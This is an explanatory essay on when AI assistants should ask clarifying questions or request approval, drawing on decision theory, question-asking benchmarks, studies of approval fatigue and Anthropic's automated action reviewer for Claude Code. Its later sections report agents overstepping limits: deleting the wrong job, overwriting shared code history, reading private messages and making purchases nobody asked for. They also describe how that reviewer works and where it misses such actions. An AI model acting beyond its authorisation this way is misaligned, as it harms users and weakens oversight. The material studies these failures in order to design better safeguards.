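The second experiment, with 120 people, was closer to an assistant's situation because it involved instructions. In one scenario, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take various actions, such as opening a particular cabinet or asking which one. Some mistakes were trivial, like opening the wrong cabinet, and others were serious, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

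Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points when there were two possibilities instead of one, and adding a third made no measurable difference. Ratings for acting fell by about 26 points with the second possibility and by another 8 with the third, although some of this drop may be because participants had more cabinets to divide their ratings among. When a mistake would have serious consequences, ratings for asking rose by only 4.5 points and ratings for acting fell by 6.6.

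How harmful a mistake would be has a surprisingly small effect, given how much it matters in the calculation about the two Sams. The doors that participants risked breaking were imaginary, which may have made them less careful. But if people do ask mainly because a request is ambiguous, an assistant that imitates them will ask too often about cabinets and not often enough about doors. The data also show that users may expect a question whenever a request has two meanings, even if the assistant could reasonably guess.

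Tsvilodub and colleagues used expected regret to explain the first experiment. Expected regret is the amount a person can expect to lose by acting now instead of with full information. It equals the value of perfect information, so for the client meeting at 90 per cent confidence it is again 7 minutes. In their model, the probability of asking rises smoothly with expected regret rather than jumping at an exact threshold. This model predicted the participants' choices better than versions that ignored uncertainty or the loss from acting wrongly, but it missed a tendency to pick the kind of drink the scenario mentioned last.

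Expected regret gives designers an upper limit on the value of any question, because no answer can do better than remove all uncertainty. If that limit is too low to justify interrupting the user, the assistant can skip drafting and simulating questions.

### When to leave the decision to the user

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine would have reason to let people switch it off. Its model also describes an ordinary approval prompt, and shows when leaving the decision to the user has value.

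In the game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The robot wants the best outcome for her but doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or announce the action and let her allow or stop it. If she knows U and chooses rationally, she stops the action only when U is negative. The robot's gain from waiting for her decision, compared with its next best option, is then the smaller of two numbers:

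gain = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

An assistant's expected gain from asking before it acts is the smaller of two numbers. The first is the expected benefit it would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the expected harm it would risk by acting without the user's approval. Suppose an assistant is 90 per cent sure that it has the right client meeting, and that acting would save the user 10 minutes if it is right but lose her 60 if it is wrong. The expected benefit is 0.9 × 10, or 9 minutes, and the expected harm is 0.1 × 60, or 6 minutes. Acting immediately is therefore worth 9 − 6, or 3 minutes. Waiting for approval is worth 9 minutes if the user would stop any mistake, so the gain from asking is 6 minutes.

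The gain from asking is never negative if the human is rational, and it is positive whenever the action might turn out either good or bad. But the game leaves out the burden of interrupting her, so a real approval prompt is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds that burden.

Waiting for approval is worth 9 minutes in this example, compared with 10 for a clarifying question before subtracting the time it takes. Approval is worth less because a plain "no" prevents the wrong move, but the assistant doesn't learn from it which meeting the user wants moved. A prompt that lets her reply "No, the other Sam" removes this difference.

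Deferring loses its value if the person chooses badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. For adults, they use a simple model in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake:

probability of allowing the action = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β))

When β is close to zero, the user almost always chooses correctly, and she makes more mistakes as β rises. If β is 5 minutes, she wrongly stops a move worth 10 minutes to her about 12 per cent of the time. She allows a move that would lose her 2 minutes about 40 per cent of the time, but almost never allows one that would lose her 60.

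For the client meeting, waiting for this user's approval is worth about 7.9 minutes, still far more than the 3 minutes for acting without it. For a private entry, waiting is worth about 7.8 minutes and acting is worth 8.8, so asking would make her worse off even if reading the prompt took no time.

The assumption that people are careful when it matters holds only if they notice that it matters. A user who approves everything by reflex gives the assistant no information, so each prompt just wastes her time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise points out that the robot can't always trust the human to be rational.

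The argument also depends on the assistant being unsure. If it is certain that the user means Patel, it will calculate that the user's approval adds nothing, and if it also believes that the user makes mistakes, it will conclude that it should act without asking. That is correct if its certainty is justified. But if it has misread the request, it will have no reason to ask, even though the user would have caught the error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend giving machines an appropriate level of uncertainty about what people want.

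### Where do the numbers come from?

One objection is that nobody knows these utilities. The user has never said that moving a meeting is worth ten minutes to her, and she probably couldn't say how bad an awkward email to Novak would be.

Any rule for when to ask implies a view of how bad mistakes and interruptions are, even if nobody has written it down. LookOut came with default utilities, which users could change. They could also set the two probability thresholds directly, and Horvitz noted that such thresholds imply a set of utilities. Suppose a user wants the assistant to be 95 per cent sure before it changes a private entry, and a question takes up one minute of her time. She is then treating a mistake as a twenty-minute loss. If she sets the same threshold for messages to clients, she is treating those mistakes as no more serious, and pointing this out might make her reconsider.

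Rough numbers are often enough. If a mistake with a client would lose the user between 30 and 120 minutes, the threshold for a one-minute question is between 97.5 and 99.2 per cent, so an assistant that is 90 per cent sure should ask in every case. Errors in the estimate matter when the assistant's confidence is close to the threshold, where acting and asking are worth almost the same. Suppose the assistant assumes a loss of 60 minutes when the true figure is 120. If it is 98.7 per cent sure, it will act when it should have asked, and the user will lose about 40 seconds on average.

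This reassurance doesn't apply to rare disasters. If moving the wrong meeting might lose the user 100 hours of work, the assistant needs to be more than 99.98 per cent sure to skip a one-minute question. Nobody could tell whether that confidence was justified until the assistant had handled thousands of similar requests, so in practice a designer might as well make it ask every time.

Some downsides are also hard to compare. Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted their model only to the bar experiment, where every option was something to say and the main downside was effort. They left the second experiment for later work because an overlong answer wastes time while breaking down the wrong door may be irreversible, and they saw no obvious common unit for measuring the two. Counting everything in minutes, as in the example of the two Sams, assumes that such a unit exists.

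REVOIR has a language model estimate how good each outcome would be, which spares the user from supplying those numbers, but the model may underestimate the harm of a mistake. If it overlooks the automatic notice to Novak, it will count the mistake as 2 minutes lost instead of 60, and at 95 per cent confidence it will move the meeting without asking. A designer can reduce that risk by setting the loss for each type of action in advance, so that anything that notifies a client counts as 60 minutes regardless of the model's estimate. The model then has to estimate only the probability that it is wrong, though the calculation still depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

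## How well do current AI models judge when to ask?

In the example of the two Sams, where asking takes the user one minute, the assistant should move a client's meeting without asking only if it is more than 98.6 per cent sure which Sam the user means. That threshold is useful only if the assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it claims to be 99 per cent sure but is right in only 90 per cent of such cases. It will always act without asking, and by the earlier calculation its overconfidence will lose the user an average of six minutes per request.

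She may not notice for a long time, because an assistant that is right only 97 per cent of the time has a better than one-in-five chance of getting fifty requests in a row right.

### Is a model right as often as it claims?

A model's confidence is calibrated if a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that calibrated confidence can still be useless. An assistant that reports 90 per cent confidence in its reading of every request, and is right 90 per cent of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which requests it has misread.

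The researchers tested an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. It searched for articles to answer 300 questions and got 65.7 per cent of them right. At each step, it estimated the probability that its final answer would be correct. When the researchers grouped these estimates by size, the gap between the agent's confidence and its success rate averaged 12.5 percentage points.

The estimates also barely separated successful runs from failed ones. When a successful run is compared with a failed one, the successful run has the higher estimate about 59 per cent of the time, while guessing would give 50 per cent. The Brier score averages the squared difference between each estimate and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. The agent scored 0.251, and a program that answered "50 per cent" every time would score 0.25.

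Lin and colleagues then adjusted the estimates to match the success rates in other runs, which cut the average gap to 2.8 points. The adjusted estimates were no better at separating successes from failures. A developer can therefore correct a model's estimates fairly easily, but the correction doesn't help an assistant find the requests it should ask about.

The researchers tested four models in all, including a commercial frontier model, on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Some overconfidence appeared only late in a task and disappeared when the researchers averaged over all steps. They warn against generalizing from these few set-ups, and an average gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't show how accurate a model is when it claims 99 per cent. Still, a threshold of 98.6 per cent is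 only 1.4 points below certainty, and even the adjusted estimates were off by twice that on average.

A model's confidence in each step also doesn't show how likely it is to complete the whole task. Suppose a task has two steps that each succeed half the time, and a calibrated model gives each a 50 per cent chance. Multiplying these gives 25 per cent for the task, which is right only if the steps are independent. If both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the task succeeds half the time, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds. Similarly, an assistant that is 98 per cent sure of each of five steps would get about 90 per cent by multiplying. But if its only possible mistake is to misread "Sam" at the start, all five steps succeed or fail together, and the task has a 98 per cent chance of success.

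### How often do models ask?

An assistant with poor estimates might still ask at sensible times. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing information from the instructions for tasks that agents could at least partly complete. They ran agents on each altered task to find out whether the missing information always, sometimes or never caused failure. The final set has 285 altered tasks. Agents could question a simulated user, a language model that had the original instructions.

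The models, which date from late 2025, differed widely in how often they asked. On 100 tasks that involved online tools, GPT-5.2 asked in 97 per cent of its attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in 50 per cent. On 100 coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Asking usually helped. Claude Opus 4.5 solved all of the tool tasks when it had complete instructions. With incomplete instructions, it solved 47 when it couldn't ask and 78 when it could. These scores overstate how well the models would do as personal assistants, because a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. For example, a model would get credit for rescheduling Sam's meeting even if it moved the wrong Sam's meeting in two of the three attempts.

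Pu and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 how available its user was. Without asking questions, the model reached 39.3 per cent of the tool tasks' intermediate goals. The table shows how many questions it asked in 300 attempts under each description of the user's availability, and how much they added to that figure.

| What the prompt said about the user | Questions | Gain in percentage points |
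|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Very busy, to be interrupted only to prevent a failure | 124 | 16.7 |

The model responded to its user's situation and asked most often when the missing detail mattered, but it held back some useful questions when the user was busy. Compared with the busy-user prompt, saying nothing about the user led to 62 more questions and a further 6.6 points. Saying that the user was waiting added another 80 questions but only 2.3 points. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the user's availability, because the prompts also contained instructions about asking, and the one with the waiting user told the model not to guess.

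A separate language model checked the agents' questions for faults. The most common fault was poor quality, mainly because agents packed several questions into one message. Among attempts that included a question, the model flagged poor quality in 97 per cent of GPT-5.2's and 45 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's. It also judged that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38 per cent of these attempts, and that Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31 per cent.

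A smaller result was that deleting a detail sometimes caused less trouble than replacing it with a vague phrase such as "the file". Agents could notice a missing detail, but a vague phrase often led them to confidently assume the wrong thing. With two Sams, the name "Sam" is vague in the same way. The main tests used deletion, so they may overstate how well models catch this kind of ambiguity.

### Putting a price on each question

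Counting questions treats a useful one and a pointless one alike. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, charge for each question according to how hard it is to read and how much it needed asking:

attention cost of a question = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Here a language model scores r, how easy the message is to read, from 0 to 20, and v, the value of asking, from 0 to 10. A question gets a high v only if it asks for information that the task requires, the user can supply, and the agent can't find in the conversation or look up. Each question therefore carries a penalty of 1 to 3 units, and a conversation's penalty is the sum. A question with r = 16 and v = 8 has a penalty of 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units.

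Suppose an assistant asks what time the meeting with Patel is, when the time is in the calendar. The question is short and clear, so it might score 20 for readability, but it might also score 0 for value, which would bring a penalty of 2 units.

To check the formula, two annotators compared pairs of conversations that had the same number of questions. Leaving out ties, they judged the conversation with the higher attention cost to be more tiring in 75 per cent of their answers. The value score alone predicted their answers almost as well, at 73.6 per cent, while the number of words in the questions did little better than chance, at 56.7 per cent. People seem to mind needless questions more than long ones. However, the pairs differed much more in value than in readability, so the study could easily have missed an effect of readability.

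### What happens when questions run out

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on 382 customer service tasks in retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. Language models played the customers, who began with a general request, such as "Find me milks & creams," and revealed details like a price limit or dietary needs only when the agent asked.

Without a limit, agents sent an average of 2.84 messages with optional questions per conversation. The researchers then limited agents to one, two or three such messages per conversation. After an agent reached the limit, the system blocked further questions and sent an instruction to proceed with the information it had.

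| Questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Task reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The third column understates how much the limits reduce the benefit of asking. Agents that never asked an optional question earned 35.4 out of 100 points, compared with 49.4 for agents with no limit. Asking therefore added only 14 points, and agents limited to one question lost half of that gain.

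Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how much the user values her attention. The questions removed by a limit of three had added about 1.8 points per unit of attention they took, so that limit is worthwhile only for a user who would give up more than that to save one unit.

The right number of messages also depends on the task. In online shopping, a limit of one message preserved 93 per cent of the gain, partly because an agent can ask about size, colour and price together. In the other three areas, it preserved only 20 to 35 per cent. Messages contained about two questions on average.

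The limits also did not count exchanges that company policy required, such as identity checks and mandatory confirmations. These added three to four messages per conversation. If each counts as one unit, the savings fall from 73, 52 and 36 per cent to about 38, 27 and 17 per cent. A personal assistant that must get approval for every outgoing email would likewise keep interrupting its user after it had used up its optional questions.

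Telling agents to ask sparingly cut the attention cost by 16 per cent. The researchers also tried a version of Dong and colleagues' value-of-information method in which the agent asked a question if it expected the answer to raise its confidence enough. This increased attention cost by 4 per cent and lowered reward by 2 points. In a check on three GPT models, the models' estimates of how much a question would help did not correlate with the value score. This version counted gains in confidence instead of better outcomes, so it isn't a fair test of the original method. But the results suggest that such methods may work poorly when a model has to supply the probabilities itself.

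### Some models get much more from a question

The models differed more in what they gained from questions than in how many they asked. The last column of the table shows the reward gained from asking divided by the attention asking required.

| Model | Reward without optional questions | Reward with unlimited questions | Attention cost | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.5 | 74.4 | 2.95 | 7.8 |
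| Grok 4.6 | 36.3 | 66.0 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.4 | 46.1 | 4.49 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.5 | 53.4 | 4.29 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.0 | 29.1 | 1.82 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.4 | 57.0 | 7.75 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.0 | 48.9 | 6.72 | 1.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.7 | 20.2 | 3.31 | 0.8 |

The two newest models are far ahead of the rest. In telecoms, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When limited to three questions, Astra scored 74.3, almost as high as without the limit.

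General ability doesn't fully explain the differences between models. Grok 4.3 had the second-highest score without asking but ranked sixth in gain per unit of cost. More thinking time may not help either, since agents in REVOIR's tests generally asked fewer questions when they reasoned for longer.

The model that scored the questions came from OpenAI, and it slightly favored questions from OpenAI's models when rating readability. This bias could change some of the close rankings, but it can't explain the gap at the top, because Grok 4.6 comes from a different company.

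If one unit of attention is worth three points of reward, Astra does best with a limit of three questions, Grok 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B with two, and the other five models with one. A developer who switches to a model that asks better questions should therefore consider raising the limit.

### Checking what the user has already said

An agent allowed only a limited number of questions can still waste them. Zhang and colleagues added a review step in which the same model approves each question, replaces it with a better one or blocks it before it reaches the user. To decide, the model consults a record of everything the user has said, word for word, and a separate summary of what the agent has found with its tools.

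Under the same limits, the review reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13 per cent and lowered reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20 per cent of the questions with low value scores and only 5 per cent of those with high ones. Without the record, the review removed good and bad questions alike, and it seemed to do slightly worse than a plain limit that took up the same amount of the user's attention. GPT-6 Astra's results show why the record matters. In telecoms, 36 per cent of the model's questions about the customer's phone line were repeats when it had no record, compared with 1 per cent when it had one.

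In online shopping, however, the review blocked questions that the agent needed to ask. If a product page listed several waist sizes, for example, the model treated the size as known, although the shopper had not said which one she wanted. Almost 95 per cent of the blocked questions concerned details that the shopper had not volunteered. When the researchers required a specific reason for each block, the reward for three GPT models rose from 40.0 to 45.2. The same rule seemed to hurt performance in retail during development, so the researchers used it only for shopping.

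A personal assistant could easily make the same mistake. It may find that Tuesday and Thursday are both free and conclude that it knows when to book dinner, but the calendar doesn't show which day the user prefers.

The shopping tests also suggest that asking too little can be a bigger problem than asking too much. Each shopper had about seven requirements that the opening request left out, and agents that could ask unlimited questions learned only 31 per cent of them.

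### When an answer comes too late

An agent can also ask a good question only after it has done most of the work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that builds a table over 30 steps before realizing that its user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.

They took 84 of the altered tasks from LHAW and prevented the agents from asking questions. Instead, the user sent the missing detail at a chosen point, as if she had forgotten to mention it. They measured that point relative to the number of actions the same model needed with complete instructions. The table shows the share of tool tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts. Some tasks left out the goal, meaning what to produce, and others left out an input, such as which file to use.

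| When the detail arrived | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the task | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

These tasks took between 6 and 20 actions, so the 10 per cent point came after the first or second action. Learning the goal then was almost as good as having it from the start, but learning it 30 per cent of the way through gave only about a quarter of the benefit.

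Gulati and colleagues conclude that a missing input remains worth asking about until roughly halfway through a task, but their figures for these tasks give that claim little support. Learning the input 10 per cent of the way through raised success by 13 points, while learning it at 30 or 50 per cent raised it by only 3, which could be chance in groups this small.

Late answers sometimes helped. In coding tasks that lacked a rule or limit, agents solved 56 per cent without it, 81 per cent if they learned it early and 68 per cent if they learned it 90 per cent of the way through. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that any clarification after the midpoint does worse than none. A programmer can often add a forgotten rule to finished code, just as an assistant can shorten a meeting it has already booked, but changing the subject of a finished report is harder.

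Which Sam the user means is a question of context, a fourth category that covers who or what a phrase refers to. The researchers expected context to matter early but had too few cases to confirm it.

They also let three models decide for themselves when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, and its first question came 43 per cent of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, with its first question halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the results for tool tasks carry over to these office tasks, questions about the goal had lost most of their value by then. The model that checked LHAW attempts for faults flagged poor timing in at most 4 per cent of them, but it could not compare an attempt with one in which the question came earlier, as the inserted messages make possible.

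An assistant may need an answer to continue a task when the user is busy. If it holds the question until she finishes a meeting, it should pause any work that depends on the answer and do something else.

### How close are these tests to private life?

Simulated users let researchers run thousands of conversations, but the results depend on the instructions those users are given. With GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, the review step raised reward by 11.7 points when customers revealed only what the agent asked about. Under the original instructions for the same tests, it lowered reward by 2.5 points. Each comparison used only 60 tasks, and Zhang and colleagues say that neither kind of customer is known to be more realistic. Simulated users also know what they want, whereas a real person who asks an assistant to arrange dinner with her sister may not have a preference until she sees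 the choices.

Using models as judges adds another uncertainty. In the OpenAI judge's scores for a sample of questions, the review step raised the average value by 3.5 points out of 100. In scores from another company's judge for the same questions, the gain was 0.7 points, which could be zero. The OpenAI judge agreed with human annotators more often, but the researchers had developed the scoring instructions with it. The annotators who rated how tiring the conversations were did so from reading them, without having to stop their own work to answer questions.

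Customer service and office work also differ from private life in what the agent can look up. An airline's agent has a booking record and a policy. A personal assistant may have ten years of its user's mail, which probably contains the answers to many of its questions, along with outdated preferences.

The tests' most important omission is how much harm a mistake would do. They measure how much of a task an agent completes, so they can't distinguish a harmless failure from one that sends a client the wrong message. LHAW varied how much a missing detail affected success, but no test varied the harm while keeping the uncertainty the same. So they don't show whether a model equally unsure about Patel's catch-up and Novak's contract meeting would be more likely to ask about Novak's.

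## Do approval prompts catch mistakes?

A developer who doubts that a model can recognize a serious mistake can make the assistant send an approval prompt before every email, purchase or change to a client's meeting, however sure it is. This protects the user only if she notices when a prompt describes the wrong action.

A user is less likely to check an approval prompt carefully if it is the fortieth of the day. This approval fatigue resembles automation complacency, except that here the system explicitly prompts the user to check. Computer security researchers studied the problem long before AI assistants existed, because phones and browsers already prompted people to approve risky steps.

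### Warnings on phones and in browsers

In 2012, an Android phone listed the permissions an app requested, such as reading text messages, on the last page before installation. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (*Android Permissions*, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another group install apps. In each study, about 17 per cent looked at the permissions. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers assessed in person, ten didn't know that the page listed permissions. Another ten knew but didn't look, including three who said they used to look and had stopped. About 90 per cent of apps requested permissions, so a list gave people little reason to suspect a particular app.

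Many people also misunderstood the lists. Survey respondents answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allowed, and only 3 per cent got all three right, though the scoring was strict and about half of all answers were at least partly correct. The wording also misled people. Android put the permission to make phone calls under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many respondents thought it let an app charge their credit card as knew it let the app place calls.

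Browser warnings did much better. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded what people did after more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The table shows how often people continued to the site despite the warning.

| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
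| The browser can't confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six warnings, most people who saw the warning heeded it. The exception was Chrome's warning about a site's identity, which users ignored twice as often as Firefox's. The number of clicks needed to dismiss a warning doesn't seem to explain the gap, because Chrome's users dismissed the warning about malicious software more often than Firefox's users did, even though dismissing it took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox.

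Part of the difference may be due to Firefox's ability to remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome warned her again on every visit. If she turns back from one suspect site and visits another nine times, she ignores one of two warnings in Firefox and nine of ten in Chrome. The repeated warnings may also have made people pay less attention. Chrome's users dismissed warnings about the most common identity error more often and faster than warnings about rarer ones. A comparison of two browsers can't separate these causes, but Google later redesigned Chrome's warning, and the share of users who heeded it rose from 37 to 62 per cent.

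A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the actions an assistant asks about are fine. In this respect, its prompts are like warnings about a website's identity, many of which are false alarms caused by badly configured sites. Warnings about malicious software are nearly always correct, so people should heed them. Researchers have to plant mistakes to find out whether people catch them.

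### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands in the permission prompts of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, which runs commands on the user's computer. Users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

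Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, stopped the command. An automated reviewer, an AI model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed the same.

The decline looks like approval fatigue, though testers late in a session may also have been tired or keen to finish. But fatigue can't be the main reason they missed so many dangerous commands, since they let through five out of six even early on.

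The testers also added little to the automated reviewer. They blocked six commands that it allowed and approved 800 that it blocked. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the reviewer alone.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making that product the default. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, and they worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40 per cent of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through. People protecting their own projects would probably catch more than 13.6 per cent, but Anthropic's study can't show how much more.

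Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real work sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3 per cent contained a severely harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated reviewer. However, Anthropic didn't randomly assign users to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

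People did better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action stopped these seven 59.6 per cent of the time.

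The participants' task was easier than the testers'. More than a third of the prompts described an action to stop, so participants didn't have to find one bad prompt among dozens. The day was short, and the prompts were in plain language. Participants may also have been happy with some of the extra actions. Of those who decided on every action themselves, 88 per cent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 per cent let it announce publicly that they were traveling. That difference suggests they were reading the prompts. Neither study gives a rate that would apply to a real person's mail and calendar.

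### Another model as the reviewer

An automated reviewer gives designers a third option between asking the user and not asking. Most actions go ahead without a message to her, but each risky one has to pass a check first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains how the company's version works:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, because programmers can review those later.
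2. A fast filter looks at every other action and answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter objects, the model looks at the action again and reasons about it at more length before deciding.
4. If it still objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to turn to the user.

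The reviewer sees what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving. It also doesn't see search results or file contents, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker.

One of Anthropic's examples resembles the problem of the two Sams. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The reviewer should block this, because the user may have meant another job. By the same reasoning, it should stop an assistant from moving Novak's meeting when the user said only "Sam". But if Novak emailed this morning to ask for Thursday, the assistant has good reason to move the meeting, and the reviewer may still block it because it doesn't have access to Novak's email. A reviewer can detect that the user didn't say which Sam she meant, but no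 reviewer can determine which one it was, so the assistant has to ask her.

In March, Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real actions in which the agent had tried to help but gone further than the user wanted. The reviewer missed 17 per cent, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The fast filter alone missed only 6.6 per cent, but it blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions. Adding the second look cut those false alarms to 0.4 per cent but let more dangerous actions through, a trade-off Anthropic accepted.

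In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Yan reports that on AmPermBench, a benchmark from outside Anthropic, automated permission systems also missed some cases in which an agent exceeded its authority after a deliberately ambiguous request.

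Anthropic wrote in March that the reviewer was a big improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but arguably worse for anyone who read each prompt carefully. In August, it made the reviewer the default in Claude Code for its individual and team plans. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started with the reviewer on, apart from a few exceptions, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

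On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the reviewer would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The company says the figures in its August article apply only to Claude Code, so they don't show how often the reviewer would miss an email to the wrong client. Programmers can also usually restore an earlier version of a file, whereas nobody can reliably recall an email. Anthropic recommends that even programmers check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

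### When is a prompt worth showing?

The earlier calculation for the two Sams assumed that the user always answers correctly. Suppose instead that she catches only a fraction d of the assistant's mistakes and corrects those she catches. As before, e is the chance that the assistant has the wrong meeting, a correct move is worth 10 minutes, a wrong one loses L minutes, and the prompt costs c minutes. Each mistake she catches turns a loss of L into a gain of 10, so compared with acting without asking,

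gain from a prompt = d × e × (10 + L) − c

A prompt is therefore better than acting when

e > c ÷ (d × (10 + L))

For Novak's meeting, where L is 60, a one-minute prompt is worth showing to a perfectly attentive user when the chance of a mistake exceeds 1.4 per cent. For a user who catches only 13.6 per cent of mistakes, the chance has to exceed 10.5 per cent. That catch rate comes from testers reading commands and is only an illustration here, since a user who knows which Sam she meant may do much better. If the assistant is 95 per cent sure, the prompt takes a minute and saves an attentive user 3.5 minutes on average, but it saves the less attentive user under half a minute, so it isn't worth showing to her.

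When a mistake is likely enough, it is also safer to leave the calendar alone than to send a prompt that the user will probably approve without reading. The table compares sending a prompt with acting and with doing nothing.

| Share of mistakes the user catches | Chance of a mistake at which a prompt is the best of the three |
|---|---|
| 100% | Over 1.4% |
| 59.6% (Yan's participants) | 2.4% to 31.8% |
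| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 10.5% to 14.9% |
| 5% (the testers after 50 prompts) | None |

With these numbers, an approval prompt is never the best choice for a user who catches less than a tenth of the assistant's mistakes. A clarifying question can still help her. If the assistant is only 80 per cent sure which Sam she means, it should ask "Patel or Novak?" so that she has to choose a name and can't just say yes.

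A user who approves by reflex may spend only a few seconds on each prompt, rather than a minute. If a prompt takes her six seconds and she catches 13.6 per cent of mistakes, it is worth showing when the chance of a mistake is above about 1 per cent. This calculation ignores each prompt's effect on the next one, so it may justify too many quick prompts. Suppose a series of prompts about trivial changes reduces the share of mistakes she catches from 17 to 5 per cent. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the assistant has wrongly chosen Novak's meeting, the benefit of asking about it falls from 0.6 minutes to less than 0.2. A designer should include that loss when deciding whether to show the trivial prompts.

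### Fewer prompts, with more in each

Akhawe and Felt recommend that designers of a new warning first estimate how often it will appear. An automated reviewer can reduce the number of prompts. Suppose one action in 1,000 is a mistake, and the reviewer is as accurate as it was in Anthropic's March tests. A user who has to approve every action sees 999 harmless prompts for each mistake. If the assistant shows her only the actions the reviewer flags, she sees about five prompts per 1,000 actions, and roughly one in six describes a real mistake.

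But having fewer prompts doesn't guarantee people will read them better. One group in Yan's experiment saw only the ten actions that an automated reviewer had flagged, including all seven that went too far. They stopped 53.9 per cent of those seven, no better than the group that was asked to approve all 18 actions. Both groups saw the same description of each action, and the experiment didn't test whether showing the reviewer's reason for flagging an action would help.

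A third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, they stopped only about 40 per cent of excessive actions, the lowest share of the three groups. It isn't clear from Yan's data why they approved so many. The groups didn't reliably differ in how much control they said they had, so a user's feeling of control is poor evidence that her prompts are protecting her.

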